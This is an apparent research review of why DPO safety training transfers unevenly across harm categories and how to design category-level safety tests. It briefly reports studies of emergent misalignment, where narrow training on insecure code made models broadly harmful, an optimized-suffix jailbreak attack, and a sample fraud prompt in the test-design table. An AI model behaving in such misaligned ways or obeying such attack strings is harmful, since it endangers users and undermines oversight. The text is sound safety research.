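The separation between harm and refusal signals is well established in small and medium-sized open models. The evidence that models use shared mechanisms to produce different kinds of harmful content is strong, but it comes from a single study of five kinds of harm, which did not include fraud, political persuasion or professional advice. None of these experiments varied which harms the safety data covered, so it is an inference that these findings explain why safety training works unevenly.

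One comparison lends the inference some support. The table groups categories by how much their remainders affected judgments of harm. The percentages are the harmful response rates that Kumar and colleagues measured after standard DPO, in different models but with nearly the same list of categories:

| Effect of the remainder | Harmful responses after standard DPO |
|---|---|
| Largest | Hate 7.1%, adult content 19.3% |
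| Smaller | Child abuse 0.0%, physical harm 8.3%, privacy 9.8%, illegal activity 21.6% |
| Little or none | Malware 24.2%, economic harm 32.6%, fraud 36.2%, professional advice 42.3%, political campaigning 43.5% |

The five categories with little or no harm signal of their own were also the five with the most harmful responses. If the two were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 462. But those five categories also made up only 11 percent of Kumar and colleagues' training prompts, and for two of them the models may never have learned that the responses were unwanted. Hate and sexual content also have distinctive vocabularies, which could produce both a strong harm signal of their own and reliable refusals.

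Even if the link is real, it has two possible explanations. The first is that the harm in fraud lies almost entirely along the general direction, so the subtraction leaves almost nothing. Training on other harms should then improve safety on fraud more than on most categories, and the high rate after standard DPO would mean that the general signal hadn't yet led to refusals. The second is that fraud produces only a weak harm signal of any kind, and the model may not represent many of the requests as harmful.

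To find out why a trained model still answers some fraud requests, a developer could measure the general harm signal at the end of each one. The direction used to measure this signal should come from matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, so that it reflects differences in wording as little as possible. A strong signal would mean that the model mainly needs to learn to act on it. Kumar and colleagues' curriculum method fits that case, since it succeeded on fraud without new examples. A weak signal would be a reason to collect more varied fraud requests.

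## What learning theory predicts about transfer between categories

Pretraining gives a language model far more capabilities than its safety training covers. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this problem mismatched generalization in 2023. The concept doesn't predict which uncovered harms a model will handle safely. That depends on how a training step on one prompt changes the model's response to another. For DPO, a few lines of calculus are enough to derive this effect.

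### How one prompt affects another

Take a prompt x with one safe and one unsafe response, and let

h(x) = log π(safe | x) − log π(unsafe | x)

where π is again the probability that the model gives to a response. The scaled margin m is β times the shift that DPO tracks, which is the amount by which h(x) exceeds the reference model's value:

m = β × (h(x) − h_ref(x))

The DPO loss for the pair is then

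L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

The effect of training on x on some other prompt x′ follows in four steps:

1. The loss falls as m rises, at a rate of σ(−m).
2. The parameters affect m only through h(x), because the reference model doesn't change. The gradient of the loss is therefore −βσ(−m)∇h(x). Here ∇h(x) is a list with one number per parameter, the rate at which h(x) changes as that parameter increases.
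3. Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss. With a step size of η, they change by ηβσ(−m)∇h(x).
4. For a small step, the change in h(x′) is roughly ∇h(x′) multiplied, number by number, by the change in the parameters, and then added up:

change in h(x′) ≈ ηβσ(−m) × ∇h(x) · ∇h(x′)

The factor σ(−m) shrinks as the model learns a pair, from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.02 when the margin m reaches 4. Further training on a prompt the model has already learned therefore hardly affects other prompts.

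The dot product of the two gradients measures how similarly h(x) and h(x′) respond to changes in the model's parameters. For example, if a model has two parameters and ∇h(x) = (2, 1), an x′ with the gradient (1, 1) gives a product of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and training on x also makes the model safer on x′. If the gradient for x′ is (−1, 2), the product is 0, and training on x doesn't change the model's safety on x′. If it is (−2, 1), the product is −3, and training on x makes the model less safe on x′.

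The formula doesn't include the subject of the prompts. A prompt about fraud and a prompt about hate could have a high product just because their safe responses use the same words, and two prompts about very different frauds could have a low one.

The formula holds only for small steps of plain gradient descent. Developers mostly use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each parameter and so change which prompts count as similar. The gradients also change as the model learns.

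### Ninety prompts in one category, ten in another

Suppose a training set has 90 prompts in category A and 10 in category B, and each training step averages the gradient over all 100. For simplicity, assume that prompts in the same category have identical gradients, with a dot product of 1. The dot product between the gradients of a prompt in A and a prompt in B is 0.8 in one case and 0.1 in a second case.

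In the first step, every prompt has σ(−m) = 0.5. Leaving out the constants that all prompts share, the margin in B grows by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 because of A, and by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 because of B's own prompts. When the similarity is low, A contributes only 0.045. The rest of the table comes from repeating this calculation over many small steps:

| | High similarity (0.8) | Low similarity (0.1) |
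|---|---|---|
| First step: growth of A's margin | 0.49 | 0.455 |
| First step: growth of B's margin | 0.41 | 0.095 |
| B's margin when A's reaches 2 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| B's margin when A's reaches 4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Steps B needs to reach 2, relative to A | 1.4 times as many | 7.7 times as many |

When similarity is high, B's small share of the data hardly matters, because most of B's improvement comes from A's prompts. When similarity is low, B depends increasingly on its own ten prompts as training goes on. A's prompts account for 47 percent of the training effect on B in the first step but only 11 percent once A's margin has reached 4, by which time the model has almost stopped learning from A.

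The model keeps improving on B if training continues, but the developer may stop too early because the average loss gets low long before the loss on B does. In the low-similarity case, when A's margin reaches 2, the average loss has fallen by 77 percent but the loss on B has fallen by only 36 percent.

The example also suggests one reason the curriculum of Kumar and colleagues helped with fraud without any new fraud examples. Each new reference model resets every margin to zero, so training on the well-covered categories starts to affect the others again. This would help with fraud only if the gradients from fraud examples resembled those from the well-covered categories.

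### Tests of the theory on real models

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derived a more general version of the formula that tracks the probability of each response separately. It has a term for similarity, a term for how far the model is from its target, and a third that depends only on the model's current predictions. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) compares this to a force acting on an object. The distance from the target supplies the force, and similarity helps determine how much of it reaches another example.

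In a simple example with handwritten digits, training a small network to label an image as a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to 4 for images of a 9, which looks similar. Its predictions for very different digits barely change.

Ren and Sutherland extend their analysis from single steps to a whole training run by assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This assumption is weaker than assuming that the gradients never change, and they checked it in experiments with digits and language models. The language models were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and each learned from 5,000 preference pairs.

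During DPO, the researchers also tracked rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses that were not in the training data. Rewordings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rewordings of the chosen ones, so the training did spread to similar text. In a related test with supervised training, the models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, whatever their topic, so similarity did not always depend on meaning. If refusals behave the same way, a stock refusal written by one model could carry over easily to other harm categories, and just as easily to harmless requests.

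The second surprise was that the chosen responses became less probable too. The margin grew only because the rejected ones fell faster. Ren and Sutherland call the cause the squeezing effect, and a model with three possible responses is enough to show it. Suppose it gives a probability of 90 percent to a vague answer, 8 percent to the safe response and 2 percent to the unsafe one, and consider only the part of the update that pushes the unsafe response down:

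| Response | Before | After one large downward push |
|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 90% | 95.9% |
| Safe response | 8% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe response | 2% | 0.3% |

The safe response has gone from 4 times to more than 11 times as probable as the unsafe one, but the model is now less likely to give it, because nearly all the freed probability went to the answer that was already most probable. DPO also pushes the safe response's probability up, but in Ren and Sutherland's experiments this wasn't enough to stop it from falling.

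The transfer formula concerns the margin between two particular responses, which limits what it can predict about safety. If a model's most likely answer to a fraud request is a harmful one that appears in no training pair, increasing the margin could even make that answer more likely. This risk is greatest when both responses in a pair come from other sources and the model would rarely produce either, as can easily happen with public preference data.

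Ren and Sutherland reduced the effect by first training the model on both responses as ordinary examples, then running DPO. The resulting model's answers won 65 to 69 percent of comparisons with standard training when ChatGPT was the judge, and 52 to 60 percent when Claude was. For safety data, however, the first stage would teach the model to write the harmful responses. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a remedy without this drawback by changing the optimizer to avoid the sharply curved directions where the squeezing grows fastest.

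### Why some preferences are faster to learn

So far, A and B have differed only in size. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) shows that a model can learn two categories at different speeds even when they are the same size.

They used DPO to teach Llama 2 7B to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it would say a given statement. Each behavior, such as agreeableness, had 500 statements that called for "Yes" and 500 that called for "No". Im and Li define preference distinguishability as the distance between the model's average internal representation of the first group and its average representation of the second. If that distance is D, then after t steps the trained weights have moved by at most

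6 × β × η × t × D

This upper bound shows that a model can't learn quickly when the two groups look alike to it, but it doesn't guarantee fast learning when they look different. A second theorem gives a minimum speed, also proportional to D, provided that the statements within each group are similar enough to one another.

Both results assume that training changes only the model's last layer, that every answer is a single token and that the representations don't vary too widely. Im and Li have no proof for training all the layers, but when they did this with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the loss again fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviors.

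When several behaviors are trained together, how much the first update helps each one depends on both its distinguishability and its similarity to the others. Im and Li represent each behavior by an arrow from its average "No" statement to its average "Yes" statement. The first update follows the average of all the arrows, and it helps each behavior in proportion to the dot product of that behavior's arrow with the average. Suppose one behavior has the long arrow (4, 0) and another has the short arrow (1, 1), with the same number of examples. The average is (2.5, 0.5). The dot product is 10 for the first behavior and 3 for the second, so the first update helps the more distinguishable behavior over three times as much.

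For safety training, this suggests that a model will learn slowly about fraud if it represents fraudulent and honest sales scripts similarly, however many fraud examples it sees. That fits the weak category-specific harm signal for fraud in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. But the theorem doesn't strictly cover the usual safety data, because it compares prompts that need opposite answers, and the safe response is always preferred in the pairs that Kumar and colleagues kept. How well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones would matter only if a developer also included harmless requests with helpful answers.

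Training also pushed the two groups of statements further apart, which made the model easier to corrupt. When Im and Li trained models on reversed labels, those that had already learned a behavior unlearned it faster than the original model learned the reversed version.

### Balanced DPO

If a model fails to learn some of what DPO should teach it, a developer could change the weights in the loss. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* does this within each pair. Its method, B-DPO, balances the safe response against the unsafe one and does not balance harm categories.

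It starts by estimating how well the model understands each response. The estimate is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, minus its uncertainty with the prompt. The better understood of the two responses then gets a smaller weight. If the safe response scores twice as high as the unsafe one, the weights are about 0.52 and 1.48, and the direction of the update changes from ∇h(x) to

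0.52 × ∇log π(safe | x) − 1.48 × ∇log π(unsafe | x)

A further factor keeps the overall strength of the update at the level of standard DPO. These are the percentages of safe responses on the StrongREJECT collection of harmful requests:

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 80.5 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 |

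The reason for the gain isn't clear. On Qwen2, the new weights alone raised standard DPO's score by only 1.3 points and the strength factor alone by 2.6, while both together raised it by 8. Because the paper gives no results by harm category, the improvement may have been mostly in categories where the model was already doing well.

In the example with 90 and 10 prompts, balancing the categories would give each prompt in B nine times the weight of a prompt in A. The model would then learn both categories at the same speed. But it would still see only ten different prompts in B, and it could learn to handle those ten without becoming safer on the rest of the category.

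### The persona account

The explanations above describe learning as an accumulation of small effects between prompts, while the persona account starts from pretraining. Text on the internet comes from many people and characters, and a model that predicts it well learns to imitate them. Post-training then selects one of these characters and refines it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out this idea in February 2026 as the persona selection model, and *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* was partly a test of it. On this view, training a model on 500 refusals to help with harassment shapes which character it plays, and a character who won't help ruin a co-worker's reputation probably won't help make a nerve agent either.

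Researchers have found evidence of such characters inside models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Miles Wang and colleagues, who found features of a "misaligned persona" whose activity predicts and controls the spread of bad behavior from narrow training. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice end up with much the same internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that behaving badly everywhere is a simpler and more stable solution for a model than behaving badly on one subject.

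The gradient-similarity and persona accounts are compatible. Training changes the model only through gradient descent, so a persona must be reflected in the gradients. If the responses to many different prompts all depend on the same character, the gradients for those prompts will share a large component and their dot products will be high. The persona account then explains why the gradients are similar.

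Reddy and colleagues looked for this connection in two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful statements the models had made on other subjects. In Mistral, the gradient of a random insecure example was more similar to those of the harmful statements than the gradient of a random secure example 86.5 percent of the time. In Qwen, the figure was 60.4 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers took these measurements after the models had learned the bad behavior, so the similarity could be a result of the spread instead of its cause.

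Their second experiment is better evidence that gradient similarity predicts what training will do. They took Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 mostly ordinary training examples, and removed the 20 percent whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. They then trained new models on the rest and attacked them by adding an optimized string of characters to harmful requests. The attack worked 37 percent of the time on Qwen 3 1.7B, compared with 47.7 percent after training on the full dataset. Removing the examples that a language model judged least safe barely lowered the rate, to 47.3 percent. The examples with harmful gradients included word problems and failed Python runs, whose subjects would not have marked them as harmful. But they measured only general safety, so it remains unknown whether the method can predict transfer between harm categories.

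### Where the two accounts disagree

A pure persona account predicts fairly even transfer. Once training has given the model a character that doesn't help people do harm, its safety should improve about as much on harms missing from the training data as on harms included in it. Gradient similarity predicts strong transfer to some harms and weak transfer to others. The harassment-only models fit the gradient similarity prediction better, since they became far less safe on chemical and biological harm than on harassment. The image models of Shayegani and colleagues also fit it better. They learned to refuse in words but went on drawing boxes for the same kinds of harm, which a person of good character wouldn't do.

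But even the models given safety training only on harassment improved greatly on chemical and biological harm, so the gradients for the two subjects must have had a lot in common. One plausible reason is that the models draw on the same character in both subjects, and another is that they draw on the same habit of refusing.

The best evidence for personas comes from training that changes the apparent motive but keeps the output the same. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for harmless teaching purposes, and bad behavior didn't spread. The code was just as insecure, but writing it for a class doesn't suggest a bad character. A theory based on gradients is also consistent with this result, because gradients depend on the prompt as well as the code, but researchers couldn't have used it to predict the result without first measuring the gradients.

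In the emergent alignment experiment, the researchers take their models' answers about ethics as evidence of distinct ethical characters, because the training data contained no questions about ethical theory and a generic "good assistant" wouldn't favor one theory over another. Textual similarity could be a simpler explanation. The refusals gave reasons, some about consequences and some about dignity, and the statements about ethics use similar language, so training on the refusals could have raised the probability of agreeing with the statements.

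The choice of constitution also affected transfer. The virtue-ethics model was safest after broad training, but the consequentialist model was safest after training on harassment alone. The researchers suggest that some ethical outlooks are better established in the pretraining text and so give the model a more coherent character to adopt. This is still a guess, because they didn't measure how well the model represented each outlook before training.

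Timing also helps distinguish the accounts. If gradient similarity stays constant, most of the transfer should happen early, while the model still has a lot to learn from each example. A change of character could come later and affect many subjects at about the same time. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared only when the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, which is hard to explain with constant similarity. This result doesn't prove that a persona was responsible, because the gradients could have become more similar during training for some other reason.

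A direct test would measure the gradient products between harm categories before any safety training, then train separate copies of the model on one category each. If the products predicted which other categories improved, and by how much, the explanation would have little need for personas. If categories with products near zero improved anyway, all at about the same point in training, the results would favor the persona account. The training and test data would also need to include harmless requests, to rule out general refusal.

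## What a category-level safety test needs

Measuring transfer between harm categories requires a reliable score for each category, and few published tests are designed to produce one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, and only 72 specify which risks they leave out.

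### Matching categories between datasets

A tester usually combines prompts from several collections, which may use the same label for different kinds of harm. *Lost in Localization* (2025) maps the categories of 11 moderation systems onto its own list. It puts OpenAI's "harassment" under insults but "harassment/threatening" under violence. A request for a threatening letter could therefore count as harassment in one test and violence in another.

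Merging categories of harm can hide a weakness in one of them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) starts from a list of 12 hazards published by MLCommons, an industry group. It merges some of them, including weapons and child sexual abuse, into broader categories because there is too little public training data to keep them separate. Weapons share a category with violence, so a good score in that category might reflect performance on violence alone.

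*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, which had to reconcile at least ten labelling schemes, follows three rules that would suit most tests:

1. Match labels by their written definitions, not by their names.
2. If a label covers two categories, record it under both and note the overlap. One Hausa dataset has a single "offensive" label for hate speech and harassment.
3. If a label fits no category, list it as outside the scheme.

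The six categories in that audit do not include fraud or leaks of personal data, so someone who looked only at them would not learn that a Swahili test on those two subjects existed. If a report said only that researchers had tested safety in Swahili, readers might wrongly assume that the test covered hate speech.

Mapping whole categories from an old taxonomy to a new one is quick, but it preserves old labelling mistakes. *DANGERLENS* (2026) assigns each prompt a new category based on its old one, without relabelling the prompts. This is risky when a developer holds out a category from training to test for transfer. If the developer removes every prompt labelled "fraud" but leaves phishing requests filed under cybercrime, the effect of training directly on fraud will look like transfer.

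### Averages that hide a category

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 harmful prompts:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Violence (600 prompts) | 60 failures, 10% | 24 failures, 4% |
| Hate (300 prompts) | 30 failures, 10% | 12 failures, 4% |
| Fraud (100 prompts) | 30 failures, 30% | 45 failures, 45% |
| Pooled failure rate | 12.0% | 8.1% |
| Equal-category average | 16.7% | 17.7% |
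| Worst category | 30% | 45% |

The pooled rate, which divides all failures by all prompts, falls by a third because nine-tenths of the prompts are about violence and hate. The equal-category average, which gives each category the same weight, rises slightly. The worst-category score shows that the model has become much less safe on fraud.

In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, all three scores improved, but by different amounts. These figures come from their published rates for the 11 named categories:

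| Harmful responses (%) | Standard DPO | Curriculum method |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| Equal-category average | 22.3 | 6.4 |
| Worst category | 43.5 (political campaigning) | 18.7 (professional advice) |

The pooled rate fell by 78 percent and the worst-category rate by 57 percent. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If the test had contained the 11 categories in the same proportions as the training data, the pooled rate under standard DPO would have been about 15 percent instead of 20.

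The worst-category score is usually an overestimate, especially with only ten prompts per category, because it is the highest of many uncertain rates. A tester can avoid this by using half the prompts to find the worst category and the other half to measure it. The equal-category average is a reasonable headline figure as long as the rate for every category appears beside it.

### Weighting by frequency and severity

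None of these averages reflects how often people make a particular kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an old model:

| Category | Not refused | Requests per 100,000 | Not refused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 50 | 1 |
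| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5,930 | 901 |

The paper's results for violence and sexual content don't follow from its own figures, so the last column corrects them. The method also counts safe answers as failures if they aren't refusals.

A category-level safety test should weight categories by severity as well as frequency, because one bad response to a suicidal user may do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories. By frequency alone, sexual content would get almost all of the developer's attention.

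Weighting failures by severity is difficult because the choice of weights can decide the result. In the invented example, if a failure on violence or hate counts five times as much as one on fraud, the weighted average of the category rates falls from 11.8 to 7.7 percent, even though the average with equal weights rises. Of the 210 benchmarks, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

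Yu and colleagues chose the weights more carefully in their own test, which covers American teenagers' mental health. They based the levels on a clinical assessment tool and had experts convert them into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the required standard 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the researchers put the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol at about 14 times that from Claude, mostly because they estimated that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health agency could use that figure to decide what to investigate first, but a developer comparing two training methods needs the unweighted rates.

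### Checking the judge in each category

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 20 percent of requests about violence and 20 percent of requests about fraud. If the judge catches 95 percent of the harmful responses about violence but only 60 percent of those about fraud, and raises no false alarms, the measured rates will be 19 and 12 percent, and fraud will look like the safer category. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varies between kinds of harm, which may bias tests towards the harms that are easiest to judge.

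The judge that Kumar and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people on 93 percent of 200 responses, half of which it had called safe and half unsafe. But 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses that it had called safe. If 13 percent of all its safe verdicts and 1 percent of its unsafe ones were wrong, a reported harmful response rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of about 22 percent:

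0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.216

The correction is probably smaller for the trained models. The sample also included responses from untrained models, which were mostly harmful, so a verdict of "safe" on one of those responses was more likely to be wrong.

Spreading 200 responses over 11 categories would leave only about 18 in each, too few to reveal a blind spot for fraud. To estimate an error rate of around 13 percent to within 5 points, people would have to check about 175 safe verdicts in every category. A newer judge doesn't remove the need for these checks, since Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the human labels on only 82 percent of the same responses.

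A panel of judges helps only if its members agree on what counts as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six judges on the same English responses. Raw agreement on safety was 92 percent for violence and other overt harms, and 74 percent for regulated advice and automated decisions. But two judges who each call 95 percent of responses safe will agree about 90 percent of the time even if they pick those responses at random. After a correction for chance, agreement was 0.60 for the overt harms and −0.04, no better than chance, for advice and decisions.

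One reason was that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses in the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. Gemini, by contrast, often overlooked missing warnings. In one case, it rated a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which also lacked one. For these categories, the judge's instructions should specify exactly what a safe answer has to include.

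A category-level safety test needs to judge whether responses are safe, not just count refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts both by searching for refusal phrases and by using Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 responses, or 10.6 percent. In 92 percent of these disagreements, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe, so treating every non-refusal as harmful would have added nearly 8,900 failures. In one group of 535 such responses, two-thirds gave an explicit legal or ethical warning.

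Some responses pass as safe only because they are useless. A judge that looks for dangerous instructions will find none in nonsense, or in a sensible answer to a different question. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave small open models harmful requests in hard-to-read forms. For some of these forms, harmful responses became rare largely because the models misunderstood the requests. One model answered with a recipe for tomato sauce. Maddula therefore sorts responses into four groups: harmful, safe, misunderstood and impossible to classify.

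Nonsensical answers can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions. Some then answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, alongside the safety score. High perplexity would flag garbled text but not a fluent, irrelevant answer such as a recipe, so the judge also needs to check whether the response addresses the request.

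### How far the test is from the training data

If the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts, a good score may show only that the model has learned its examples. Kumar and colleagues checked how similar the two sets of prompts were by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. They reported its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen training prompt.

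Suppose three training prompts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three test prompts score 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a test prompt with a training prompt, and the test prompt scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

The test prompts were clearly different from the training prompts. The AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three test collections, compared with 0.503 for two random halves of the training prompts, as expected for prompts from the same source.

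The AUC doesn't show whether the difference matters for safety. A classifier could separate commands from questions almost perfectly even if both were requests for the same things. AdvBench was the easiest collection to tell apart, but after standard DPO, LLaMA and Yi gave fewer harmful responses to it than to the other two, while Qwen gave more.

The classifier may also have relied partly on subject matter. Categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts accounted for 14 percent of the training set but 39 percent of the test set. Calculating the AUC separately within each category would remove this effect.

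Even when the AUC is high, a few test prompts may be copies of training prompts, so a developer should find the most similar training prompt for each test prompt. After removing the copies, the developer can compare failure rates on test prompts that are close to the training prompts and those that are further away. If the failure rate rises steeply with distance for fraud but not for hate, what the model learned about fraud is narrower than what it learned about hate.

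Using more than one test collection is also worthwhile. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained a Llama model on school mathematics and found that it was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

### Harmless counterparts, implicit versions and held-out categories

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for AI systems that carry out tasks, and 24 of them measured only safety, which rewards refusing everything. For a chat model, one way to avoid this is to write the prompts in sets of four:

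| | Purpose stated | Purpose implied |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Write a fake tax bill to trick my grandfather into paying me." | "Grandad pays anything that looks official. Make a $900 tax bill with my account number on it." |
| Harmless | "Write a note warning my grandfather about fake tax bills." | "Grandad pays anything that looks official. Make a checklist he can go through before he pays." |

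Comparing the two harmful prompts shows whether the model misses implied harm.

Related prompts also make the comparison more precise. Suppose a model fails on 20 percent of 300 openly harmful requests and 30 percent of 300 implicit ones. If the two lists are unrelated, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 7 points. If each open request is paired with a related implicit one, and the model fails on only one of the two in a fifth of the pairs, the margin is about 5 points. Unrelated lists would need nearly 600 prompts each to be as precise.

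The judge needs a separate check on the implicit prompts. Yu and colleagues included direct and indirect disclosures in their test for teenagers, and their automated judge matched an expert exactly on 77 percent of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose when the expert inferred something the words didn't state.

To measure transfer, the developer should give the same sets of four to a copy of the model trained without one category and a copy trained on every category.

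### How many prompts

If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent, this chance first drops below 5 percent at n = 299. A tester who sees no failures in about 300 prompts can therefore put the rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. When there are no failures, a common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.

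| Aim in one category | Independent prompts |
|---|---|
| Show a rate below 5%, with no failures | 59 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with no failures | 299 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with one failure | 473 |
| Show a rate below 1%, with two failures | 628 |
| Show a rate below 0.1%, with no failures | 2,995 |
| Estimate a rate near 20% to within 5 points | 246 |
| Estimate a rate near 20% to within 3 points | 683 |

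The upper limits given earlier for SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench use a 2.5 percent chance of error instead of 5. At that level, a limit of 1 percent requires 368 prompts. A developer who wants to be 95 percent confident of a 1 percent limit in 12 categories at once needs about 546 prompts in each.

Errors by the judge weaken these limits. If the judge misses 40 percent of harmful responses about fraud, 299 prompts with no reported failures show only that the true failure rate is below about 1.7 percent, rather than below 1 percent.

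Several responses to one prompt are no more independent than the reworded requests in AIR-Bench. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Collecting more responses to the same prompts improves only the estimate of performance on the fixed set.

However, sampling many responses to the same prompt reveals rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found prompts that produced a harmful response only after 10,000 or more attempts. A single response to such a prompt will almost always look safe, but if a million users sent the prompt, about 100 could receive a harmful response.

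### What the full test costs

With 12 categories and 300 sets of four prompts in each, the test has 14,400 prompts. Running them takes little effort compared with the human work. Checking the judge takes 200 person-hours if two people each spend two minutes on each of 250 responses per category. Language models can draft the prompts, but people still have to confirm that each harmless version is harmless and that the implied purpose is clear enough to notice.

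Holding out categories requires additional training runs. Kumar and colleagues used 450 to 600 hours on one graphics card for 45 main training runs and their evaluations, or 10 to 13 hours per run. At that rate, holding out each of 12 categories in turn, with three runs each, would take 360 to 480 hours for one small model. For a large commercial model, it may be practical to hold out only two or three categories.

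Severity is more useful for deciding how many sets to write for each category than for calculating an average. A developer could write 300 sets for each of the four categories where a failure would do the most harm and 59 for each of the other eight. That would reduce the test to 6,688 prompts and still give every category its own result. A limit of 0.1 percent, which requires 2,995 prompts, makes sense only where a single failure could be catastrophic.

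The developer should set the acceptable failure rate for each category before seeing any results. If the model fails on fraud and the developer trains it on the failed prompts, the next test will need new fraud prompts, because the old ones are now training data.
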